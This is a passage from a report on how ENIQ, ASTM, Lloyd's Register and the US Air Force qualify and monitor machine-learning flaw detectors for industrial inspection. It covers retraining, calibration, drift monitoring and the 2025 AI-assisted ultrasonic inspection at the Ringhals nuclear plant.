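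Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the new version may find oxide films but miss pores that the old one found. The plant therefore also has to repeat the test on the old flaws. ASTM suggests using the earlier qualification images as a basis for the repeat test. But if a developer trains five new versions and picks the one that does best on those images, its score will overstate its performance. ENIQ prevents this by leaving the images with the qualification body, which should not reveal details of flaws that it intends to use again.

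Meanwhile, the old version can stay in service for the defects it was qualified to find. ENIQ outlines an arrangement in which a second network learns from new inspection data while the qualified one remains frozen. Nobody may use the second network's results in inspections until it qualifies as the next version. ENIQ mentions this only as a possibility and leaves continuous learning outside the scope of its recommendations.

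When a detector changes, someone has to decide how much of the qualification to repeat. Under ENIQ's methodology, every technical change goes to the qualification body, which either extends the certificate or asks for further checks. ASTM calls for verification after any change and requalification after a significant one. Retraining would probably count as significant, since it alters the parameters that had to stay fixed. For a ship, the Lloyd's Register note could guide the work, but the society's binding requirements would still apply.

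### Explanation, calibration and monitoring

None of these rules requires a heatmap, a prototype or a written reason for each mark as a condition of approval. ENIQ asks for an explanation of the system's algorithm, its data and the ways it might fail. Lloyd's Register goes furthest by naming explainability as a consideration, but its summary does not specify what an explanation must contain or how to test whether it is faithful. A supplier could therefore satisfy a general request for explainability with heatmaps that only look plausible.

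ASTM's performance measures do not include score calibration, and ENIQ does not require it either. The "95% confidence" in these documents refers to the precision of a measured detection rate, not to the score of a box. An inspection could pass qualification with badly calibrated scores, as long as the fixed threshold produces enough hits and few enough false calls. Leaving out calibration is reasonable if operators see only the boxes. If they also use the scores to decide which boxes to dismiss, the trial should show them the scores too, because ASTM's rule is to test the system as it will be used.

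The US Air Force comes closest to relying on demonstrated performance alone. In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (2023), Lindgren, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, explains that aviation often validates an inspection through a POD study, whose results are used to calculate risk. The Air Force used this approach to validate a method that combined machine learning with rules and physical models, which it deployed in 2004. Lindgren also shows why average error is not enough. In a test on synthetic data, networks trained on small datasets sometimes made errors far above the average, even with almost no noise, and he compares these to missing a large flaw. He wants human inspectors to keep checking data quality and unusual indications.

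Monitoring gets more attention. ASTM expects a plant to monitor and control the system in production. In its worked example, the plant tests the system with a reference part at the start and end of each shift. The test would reveal a deteriorating X-ray sensor, but not a new type of defect, because the reference part stays the same. Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping magazine, reports that Lloyd's Register's general work on AI includes monitoring for performance drift.

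ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate closely because it expects a decline in a network's performance to appear there first, since there is far more sound material to flag wrongly than there are flaws to miss. For example, a detector might normally make 100 false calls a week on 1,000 radiographs containing 10 flaws. If false calls occur independently, their number will usually vary by about 10 from week to week, so a rise to 130 would stand out. If the miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the detector would miss one more flaw every two weeks, which would probably go unnoticed.

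However, a detector can get worse without making more false calls. If a shorter exposure lowers the scores of both real flaws and harmless marks, the detector misses more flaws but makes fewer false calls, which operators may mistake for an improvement. A plant should therefore investigate a fall to 70 as carefully as a rise to 130, and regularly insert images with known flaws to measure misses directly.

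### The inspection at Ringhals

On 3 June 2025, the Ringhals nuclear power station in Sweden used AI to evaluate data in a qualified inspection, which was a first according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. The inspection uses ultrasound to look for cracks around the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The Finnish company Trueflaw and the US research institute EPRI developed the system, Wesdyne carried out the inspection, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification. *PBM2*, a document on qualification requirements, quotes Swedish regulations that require nuclear plants to use inspection systems qualified to detect, characterise and size defects in important components.

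Each lid has 60 to 80 of these openings. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) cites an estimate of about 90 minutes to review the data for one opening, which comes to 90 to 120 hours per lid. Nearly all the data show nothing unusual. In field trials, the network flagged about 3% of the data for analysts to examine. If review time fell in proportion, it would drop to about three or four hours per lid, although EPRI Journal gives no measured times from Ringhals.

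The developers trained the network on data from cancelled or decommissioned components, to which they added virtual flaws. Virkkunen (2025), who heads Trueflaw, describes a gradual approach, with a first model in 2020, a 2021 test in which the network found every flaw in the qualification data, and US field trials in 2022 and 2023. The plan at Ringhals was ambitious because the network would screen all the data before the analysts saw any, as in ENIQ's preselection case.

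The Swedish process included an open and a blind stage, although ENIQ suggested a single blind trial. In the blind stage, the frozen network had to find every known flaw on its own before the analysts received the areas it flagged. The analysts could also see the rest of the data. Everyone who took the test passed. EPRI Journal does not give the number of flaws, so the detection rate the trial demonstrated is unclear. It also gives no pass rate for analysts without the network, so the result does not show that the network helped them.

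At the first of two outages, the analysts did not trust the network and rechecked all the data. After several days, they were confident that it was not missing anything, and the plant relied on it from the start of the second outage. Rechecking was a sensible precaution, but flaws are so rare that several days without a discovered miss are weak evidence of a high detection rate. The blind trial and the technical justification together provide stronger evidence.

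Virkkunen also reports that the company Dekra has used a network since 2019 in its ultrasonic inspection of hollow axles, with the inspector looking only at the places it marks. He does not describe a formal qualification for this inspection. He and a member of the Swedish Qualification Centre both contributed to ENIQ's recommendations on machine learning. Such overlap is common in a small field, but it means that Ringhals was not an independent test of those recommendations.
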